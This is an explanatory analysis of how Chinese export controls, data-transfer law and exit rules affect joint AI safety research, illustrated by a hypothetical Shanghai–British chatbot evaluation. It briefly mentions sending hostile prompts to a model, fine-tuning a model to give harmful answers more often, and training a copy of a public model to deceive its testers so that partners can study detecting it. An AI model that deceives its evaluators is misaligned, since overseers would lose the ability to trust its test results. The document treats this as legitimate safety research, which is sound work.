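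The exclusion applies only to technology that is already public, so a company releasing the weights of a restricted model for the first time would need an automatic licence. After that, anyone could pass on the same weights without a licence. In its answers on papers, the ministry mentions only those already published and does not explain whether the first publication of a restricted technique also needs a licence. Officials probably do not intend to license papers one by one, but a cautious university could conclude from the omission that each paper needs a licence.

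Foreigners could still use restricted models over the internet. The ministry excludes from the controls access through a programming interface (API), a website or an app, as well as lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This is very helpful for red-teaming, because a lab in Toronto, for example, can send a Chinese model 50,000 hostile prompts through its API without the model's weights leaving China.

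An API is much less useful for studying a model's internals, because researchers need the weights or some way to read the model's intermediate computations. Installing a restricted model on a foreign university's servers counts as overseas deployment and would need a licence. A Chinese company might get an automatic licence to put the model on its own cloud abroad, which the ministry gives as an example of a lower-risk arrangement. The company could then let the foreign lab run approved experiments there.

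### Sharing with a co-author before publication

Joint research depends on sharing material that is not yet public, which the exclusion does not cover. Suppose a company in Hangzhou plans to release a model's weights publicly in three months, and a Toronto lab wants them now so that the partners can publish a safety study on the day of the release. Despite the planned release, the exclusion would not cover sending the weights today, because the technology has not "already" entered the public domain.

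Sending the weights to a co-author less clearly needs registration under the order now in force. The closest trigger in the order is licensing technology for use abroad. Written permission from the company for the lab to run the model looks like a licence, even if it is free and lasts only until the paper comes out. The company could argue that letting a colleague examine a model is scholarship and not trade, but registering would be safer. The technology trade regulations also cover transfers made through "economic and technological cooperation", and the ministry's main test for models going abroad is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

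Drafts of papers usually raise fewer problems. A manuscript that reports only how often the model gave dangerous answers transfers no technology worth controlling. It might do so if it also explains how the company trained the model, in enough detail for the Toronto lab to repeat the work. The partners could keep that explanation out of shared drafts until the company publishes it, but the foreign authors would then be putting their names to a method they had not been able to check.

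Altered versions of public models raise another difficulty. A Chinese team might train a copy of Kimi K3, whose weights are published, to deceive its testers so that the team's partners can study how to catch it. The altered version is not public, and it still has more than 2 trillion parameters. The team could send only a small file of changes for the partner to apply to its own copy. Nobody seems to have settled whether officials would judge that file by itself or the full model it produces. Publishing the changes would avoid the question, though a team may not want to release a deceptive model to everyone.

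Once the final list takes effect, the automatic licence for joint research could solve most of these problems, but the research must use "foreign resources", a term the ministry's answers do not define. A project running on the Toronto lab's computers would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a project would qualify if the Canadians contributed two researchers and some ideas while all the computing happened in Hangzhou. The ministry lists joint research among activities of interest to companies, such as making chips abroad, and does not mention universities. It could easily add a sentence covering academic partners, which would help safety research more than any change to the thresholds.

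### How narrow the controls are in practice

Officials present the revision as routine. The ministries have amended the catalogue several times since 2001, and the spokesperson described the new entries as precise, limited and aimed at no particular country. Products made with a listed technology remain outside the controls, and the ministry promises to remove technologies as they become outdated. It also consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies. Two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept adjusting the AI entries over several months as the industry changed.

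Other countries have similar controls, as Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, pointed out in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted.

玉渊谭天 contrasts the Chinese list, which it says is based on objective technical measures, with American proposals to sort countries by how much Washington trusts them. The main thresholds are based on such measures, but the extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization is not. Safety researchers abroad will like the commentary's argument that open weights let many more institutions check a model for dangers and reproduce one another's findings, because testing a model costs far less than training it.

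Early experience also supports the official view. By 23 October, a week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to 玉渊谭天. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls the world's largest open model by parameter count. The newspaper does not mention whether Moonshot registered first, but the rules did not stop a release of this size.

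The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are weaker evidence of how the system would work for universities. The two companies are well known, and the government had good reason to show that the system worked for them. A professor who wants to send one unreleased model to one foreign colleague is in a different position from a company making a release that the government has publicly encouraged. The account of the registrations also comes from state media, and it omits how long each one took, whether officials asked for changes, and whether any company asked about registering and then gave up.

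The DeepSeek case helps answer whether sending unreleased model weights privately to a co-author requires registration. If companies register before an open-source release, they, and presumably the ministry, regard unreleased weights as technology the order can cover. This makes it harder to argue that a private transfer needs no registration.

Critics reasonably say that much still depends on officials. They decide which data is important and what counts as joint research using foreign resources, and the ministry can issue a notice requiring registration in new situations. In the meantime, exporters have to judge their own cases. The lawyers who helped with the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now want clearer operating guidance. China Money Network reported Xu's more relaxed view that export control does not mean an export ban in most cases. Most applications may well succeed, but a university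 lawyer who cannot tell whether an application is necessary may still advise against the project.

The new catalogue entries could also bring more files under the data rules, because data about listed technologies can count as important data. An automatic licence would not shorten the CAC's security assessment, so a team that got the licence in a day might wait another three months to use it.

### Travel by AI staff and the new exit rules

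Researchers can also carry technology abroad without sending a file, and the government has been paying closer attention to who leaves. In May 2026 Bloomberg News reported restrictions on foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links such restrictions to fears that Western companies were poaching senior engineers. More reports of travel approvals for AI staff followed in September.

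This approval is in addition to the ordinary permission that universities require for official trips. No published national rule is known to set out which AI staff need it, who gives it or how long it takes. A company engineer due to present joint work at a conference may therefore not know until late whether they can go, and foreign partners would be wise to have a second speaker ready.

The State Council's exit rules are formal and apply much more widely. They took effect on 15 September 2026, and officials can use them to bar citizens who break technology import and export rules from leaving China, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. Officials can also stop people who engaged in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

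Reports differ on how much proof officials need. AFP describes people who *violate* the technology rules, but the state newspaper China Daily, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, referred to those *suspected* of violating them in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. If suspicion is enough, a researcher could be barred from traveling before anyone has decided whether they broke the rules.

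This makes the registration order riskier for individuals. An exporter must judge alone whether an unreleased model is on the list and whether giving it to a co-author counts as licensing. A wrong judgement could breach the technology trade rules, and the person who sent the file might then face an exit ban as well as any penalty their employer receives. It would be odd to treat an honest mistake about a small research model as a threat to national technological security, and no academic is publicly known to have been banned from leaving China under these rules for sharing AI research. However, the rules have been in force for less than three months, and China does not publicise exit bans.

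Global Times argued in an editorial that the rules merely streamline and refine existing ones, for instance by improving travel advice about countries where citizens risk kidnapping or fraud. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define security activities vaguely and adjust the definition easily, so outsiders would have to wait for actual cases to learn what the rules mean. Dylan Loh, also in Singapore, thought the rules were meant to send a message about leaks in sensitive areas.

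Exit bans were already becoming more common. The human rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. That total covers legal cases in general, so it doesn't show how many researchers are affected, but it does show that courts use exit bans routinely. People often learn of a ban only when they try to leave.

Foreign researchers visiting China also have some reason for concern, although AFP describes the September rules as restrictions on citizens. Chong pointed to reports of exit bans on foreign nationals and to the detention of Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June 2026. China says Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case had no reported connection with AI, but a university abroad may consider it when deciding whether to send a doctoral student to Beijing for six months.

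Meeting by video avoids the exit rules but not the technology controls. An engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign team on a call passes on the same knowledge as one who explains it in person in Singapore. A talk about results that are already public should be fine in either setting. Questions are harder to handle, because a speaker who is asked how the model was trained must decide quickly how much of the answer is already in the paper.

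## One joint safety project taken through the rules step by step

The project below is hypothetical, and the rules are those in force in early December 2026. A public university in Shanghai and a research group at a British university want to know when a Chinese chatbot gives harmful answers. The Shanghai team runs the chatbot for volunteers and wants to share five things:

- chat logs from 60,000 adult users, 12,000 of whom mention details of their health and are identifiable;
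- 5,000 test prompts that the researchers wrote, with the model's outputs;
- the weights of an openly published model with 30 billion parameters, which the team has fine-tuned (trained further) on invented conversations so that it gives harmful answers more often;
- an undisclosed flaw in a company's chatbot app that lets one user open another's files;
- a draft paper.

This example assumes that the university has exported no other personal information this year, that no regulator has classed its data as important, and that its lawyers do not consider it a state body. If they did, the university would need a security assessment to export even one identifiable conversation.

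### The five items

Only the stages run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the ethics committee have official time limits, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Item | Main rule | Approval | Likely time | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | PIPL | Security assessment for the health details | About five months | Whether the transfer is necessary |
| Prompts and outputs | PIPL, if outputs describe real people | University only | About a month | Whether a jailbreak could count as a security flaw |
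| Fine-tuned weights | Technology export catalogue | Probably none outside the university | A few weeks | Whether another export list applies |
| Undisclosed flaw | 2021 rules on security flaws | None available | Until the company fixes and discloses it | When a repaired flaw counts as disclosed |
| Draft paper | Secrecy rules | University secrecy review | Days to more than a month | When co-authors may read drafts |

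The 12,000 users with health details put the university over the 10,000-person limit for sensitive information, so it needs a security assessment. It could send the other 48,000 users' logs without an assessment if they contain nothing sensitive. It must still tell all 60,000 people who the British recipient is, and will normally need separate consent from each of them.

If fewer than 10,000 of the 12,000 people consent, the university can send their health details under a standard contract instead, so it makes sense to ask for consent before choosing a procedure. The paper would have to acknowledge that people who agree to share conversations about their health may differ from those who refuse.

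The official stages of an assessment take up to 57 working days. If the university applied on 7 December 2026, it might not get a decision until early March 2027, because Chinese New Year falls in February. With up to 30 days for ethics review and perhaps six weeks to collect consent, the whole process would take about five months, or longer if the CAC extended its review.

The application must also justify sending the conversations themselves. It could explain that the group includes drug safety specialists who must read an answer in context to judge whether it was dangerous. A general wish for more people to examine the data is a weak reason.

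The result also depends on the exporter. Under Beijing's list, an AI company there could send the same 12,000 people's text with only a standard contract.

The prompts need no CAC approval because the researchers invented them, but someone has to read the outputs before they leave China. At two minutes each, 5,000 outputs would take one person about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The reviewer should look for real people's details and for traces of the flaw. An output that displays a stranger's file, for example, would contain both.

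The weights are probably easier to send than the logs. If the original model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual estimate, roughly a fifteenth of the proposed limit. Its 30 billion parameters are also far below the limit of 2 trillion. The team should not need to register the transfer unless the model ranks among the world's top ten or falls under another entry, such as the one for generating malicious code.

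The university would also have to check a second export regime. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Han Kun, explains that controls under the Export Control Law apply alongside the technology catalogue and only partly overlap with it. These controls cover *dual-use* items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. A model tuned to give bad medical advice is unlikely to raise a dual-use question, but one tuned to explain how to make a nerve agent might.

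If the team had tuned the model on the chat logs instead of invented conversations, sending the weights could also have exported personal information.

The British group cannot lawfully receive details of the flaw from Shanghai until the flaw is disclosed, however long that takes. Security researchers in many countries publish after about 90 days even if no fix exists. If the British group found the same flaw independently, it could also publish then, but the Shanghai authors would be safer leaving their names off the publication.

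A draft paper on ordinary chatbot failures is unlikely to contain a state secret. The team could still ask its classification officer about the topic before sharing drafts, and keep a written record of the answer.

### Dropping, reducing or anonymising the health records

If the team removes every conversation that mentions health, and the remaining logs contain nothing else sensitive, such as bank details or precise locations, the university no longer has to complete a CAC procedure. It can keep those users' other conversations, since 60,000 people is below the limit of 100,000 for ordinary personal information. But the study would lose the conversations about medication and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

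Cutting the health records to 9,000 people would make the process much easier, because the university would then need only a standard contract or certification. If it chose the contract, it could begin the transfer as soon as the contract took effect, and would have 10 working days from that date to file the contract with the authorities.

The loss of precision is small. Suppose the team wants to estimate the share of users who received a harmful answer. If it selects *n* users at random and finds a share *p*, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

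1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If *p* is 5%, the margin is 0.39 percentage points with 12,000 users and 0.45 points with 9,000. The extra 3,000 users would narrow the margin by 0.06 points but could delay the project by about three months. They would matter more in a search for rare failures. An answer that harms one user in 3,000 would probably appear about four times in the larger sample and three times in the smaller one.

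The university must leave out the other 3,000 people permanently. Although the annual count resets on 1 January, the university cannot send 9,000 people's records in December and the rest in January, because the CAC's 2023 measures on the standard contract forbid exporters from splitting up a transfer to avoid an assessment. The limit also covers the whole university, so its medical school could export sensitive information on only 999 more people that year without an assessment.

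The PIPL would not apply if the university anonymised all 12,000 users' health conversations, but this is the riskiest of the three options because the conversations are free text. If a regulator later decided that readers could still identify the users, the university would have exported 12,000 people's sensitive information without approval. Checking the conversations would also be slow. Even at one conversation per user and five minutes per conversation, it would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks, which is more than twice as long as the official stages of the assessment.

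### Important data, remote logins and open release

Suppose the team had tuned the model on road images that a regulator classes as important data. The October 2026 draft could then cover the model despite its small size, unless officials accepted that an experimental model provides no service. For now, the university would have to register before licensing the model to the British group. Once the final list takes effect, it would need a licence, which could take up to 45 working days, or almost no time if the project qualified for an automatic one.

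Tuning the model again without the important data would often be simpler, and might take a few days for a model of this size. If the data were *core* data and the draft covered the model, no licence would be available. In either case, sending the images themselves would be a separate data export.

A remote login has opposite effects on the logs and the model. The CAC counts viewing data from abroad as export, so the health records would still need an assessment even if the British group could not copy them. The flaw must also stay hidden, because showing it on a screen discloses it just as emailing it would.

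The model is easier to use from abroad. The proposed controls don't cover online access, according to the commerce ministry's answers reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), so the British group could query the model from Britain even if it were large enough to be restricted.

A login that lets the British group copy the weights would clearly go beyond online access. A login that shows the model's internal computations but blocks downloads, which many safety researchers would want, is harder to classify. 刘 and colleagues find that Chinese regulators are looking beyond formal changes of ownership, so officials might well ask what the British group could learn from each session.

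Releasing the weights openly first would avoid the proposed export controls, which exclude technology that is already public. The British group could then download the model like anyone else. At 30 billion parameters, the first release would probably not need registration either.

Open release is a poor solution for this model because the team deliberately made it more harmful and could not recall the copies. Sharing the prompts and training recipe privately would let the British group make its own version from the public original. Releasing the weights would not clear the chat logs or the flaw for sharing.

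### Ways to work without exporting the records

Four designs let the partners avoid sending most or all of the protected material. Each makes it harder, in a different way, to reproduce the results or check a partner's claims.

#### Public and synthetic data

The experiment is easiest to reproduce if both teams use public test sets or invented conversations, because anyone can repeat it and each team can check all of the other's work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version appeared in May 2024, is an example of joint work based on public material. Contributors from 30 countries, including China and the United States, reviewed existing research on AI risks without needing private records from China.

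Results from invented tests may not apply to real users. Researchers who invent a worried patient tend to write clear questions, but real patients leave things out, change the subject and misspell drug names. A model could therefore pass 5,000 invented tests and still fail in ordinary use.

*Synthetic data*, which a computer generates to resemble real records, can come closer to real conversations, but a generator trained on the chat logs might repeat parts of them. The Shanghai team would have to check the generator's output for real people's details before sending it abroad. The British group would have to rely on the Shanghai team's comparison to know how closely the synthetic conversations resembled the originals.

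#### Running the code where the data sits

The British group could write the analysis code and send it to Shanghai, where the local team would run it on all 60,000 users' logs. The records would stay in China, and nobody abroad would see them. The study would still use real conversations, but only people with lawful access to the Shanghai server could reproduce the result.

*Advancing COVID-19 diagnosis with privacy-preserving collaboration in artificial intelligence* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese–British project that used a related method to train a model on chest scans from 3,336 patients at 23 hospitals in the two countries. Each hospital trained the model on its own scans and shared what the model had learned, but not the scans themselves. The model detected 97% of COVID-19 cases in the Chinese tests but only 73% in the British ones. A partner who cannot look at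 the other side's scans will find it hard to work out why the results differ.

That project collected its data before the PIPL took effect, so it does not show how a Chinese university would handle a similar proposal today. Its method also sends model parameters between countries, so for a large enough model, the partners would have avoided a data export but still faced the technology controls.

The British group can check some of the work without seeing any records. It could write 60 invented conversations, decide the correct score for each and ask the Shanghai team to mix them in with the real ones. If the scoring goes wrong in 5% of cases, the chance that at least one planted conversation reveals the problem is

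1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

This works well for honest mistakes. A dishonest partner who recognised the planted conversations could score them carefully and invent everything else.

The Shanghai team could also publish a *hash* of its data file before the analysis begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. Another Chinese university could later use the hash to confirm that it was checking the same file. The hash would not prove that the conversations were genuine, but it would stop anyone from secretly removing inconvenient ones after seeing the results.

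#### Sharing only totals

The Shanghai team could write and run the analysis itself and send only summary figures, such as the share of medical questions that received a dangerous answer. This is the quickest way to use the real logs. Figures for very small groups could still identify someone, such as the one user with a rare disease in a named county, so the team might leave out any group with fewer than ten people.

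This design gives the British group the least chance of the four to check its partner's claims. The group and the paper's readers could spot totals that do not add up, but not a badly worded question, a biased rater or a misunderstanding of what counts as harmful. Publishing the scoring rules, the code and a set of invented examples would help them check, and an independent Chinese team could repeat the analysis if it had lawful access to the logs.

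#### Parallel experiments on an agreed protocol

Each team could instead study its own users in its own country, following the same written protocol. The protocol would specify how to choose conversations, what counts as harmful and how to handle disagreements between raters. The partners would then exchange totals. Neither team could inspect the other's records, but if both found the same pattern, the finding would be stronger than a result from one dataset.

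A disagreement would be harder to interpret. Suppose the Shanghai team reports harmful answers to 4% of users and the British team reports 7%. The models may differ, British users may ask riskier questions, or the British raters may be stricter. The teams can test whether the raters differ by both scoring the same 5,000 shareable outputs. If the British team finds harm in 8% of these outputs and the Shanghai team in 5%, at least part of the gap comes from the scoring.

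In the nearest government precedent, an international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot test with two shared software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. China did not take part, but a Chinese team could run the same kind of software on its own computers and return only the scores.

### Which safety work carries the least security risk

Lawful projects can still worry the two governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of safety research by how much cooperation could harm a country's security. The criteria are whether the work could make AI more dangerous in general, give a rival an advantage, reveal sensitive information or allow sabotage.

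They judge two areas easier than the others. One is *verification*, which means checking a claim someone has already made about an AI system. Asking what data a model learned from could reveal secrets, but testing the claim that it learned from a particular dataset need not reveal anything else. The other is protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, because the partners mostly write down what both already know.

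The two harder areas are shared infrastructure and evaluations. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as to test a safe one, or could hide a back door in jointly built software. Evaluations can expose what a country knows about weapons or its own digital defences, and can spread techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid either area.

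The parts of the Shanghai evaluation project carry different risks. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in building a benchmark together, which is close to what the partners would do with the 5,000 prompts. They are more cautious about joint testing that gives a partner privileged access to models and test systems, which a login to the Shanghai server might do. Testing for false or biased content is also less sensitive than testing a model's ability to attack computer networks.

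These risk rankings do not match how hard it is to get Chinese approval, so partners have to consider the security risk and the legal category separately. A study of bad dietary advice has almost no military value, but it needs a security assessment because its data covers 12,000 identifiable patients. A benchmark of invented hacking tasks could worry both governments much more, but it contains no personal information and might leave China without any CAC procedure.

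The rankings are also judgements, since the paper does not measure how often cooperation has caused harm. All of its authors work at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. Still, co-authorship data show that some kind of cooperation is common. By the paper's count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and remained so in the later years with complete data, although most of the American work had no foreign co-author.

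Verification research could eventually make it easier to trust results from data that cannot leave China. Bucknall and colleagues describe *verifiable audits*, which let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate. With a mature version of this method, the Shanghai team could prove that it had run the agreed code on the agreed file without showing anyone the conversations. Early versions of some of the techniques already exist, and the partners could develop them on public data. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing this work in the open and paying people who find errors, so that neither side can hide a way to cheat.

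### A version the partners could start sooner

The partners could begin by sharing the protocol, the 5,000 prompts and the screened outputs, probably about a month after ethics approval. Both teams would score the outputs separately, then settle disagreements about what counts as harmful. The British group could test the original model using its public weights and would not need the more harmful version at first. Meanwhile, the Shanghai team would report the flaw to the company and omit it from everything sent abroad.

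The Shanghai team could then run the agreed code on its own logs, with the 60 planted conversations mixed in, and send back totals. It would need a legal ground for using the logs in research, but it would not need consent to send them abroad. If the British group still could not explain a pattern in the totals, the university could seek consent to share a random sample of the relevant health conversations, perhaps from 2,000 users, under a standard contract. By then it could explain exactly why the British group needed to read them.
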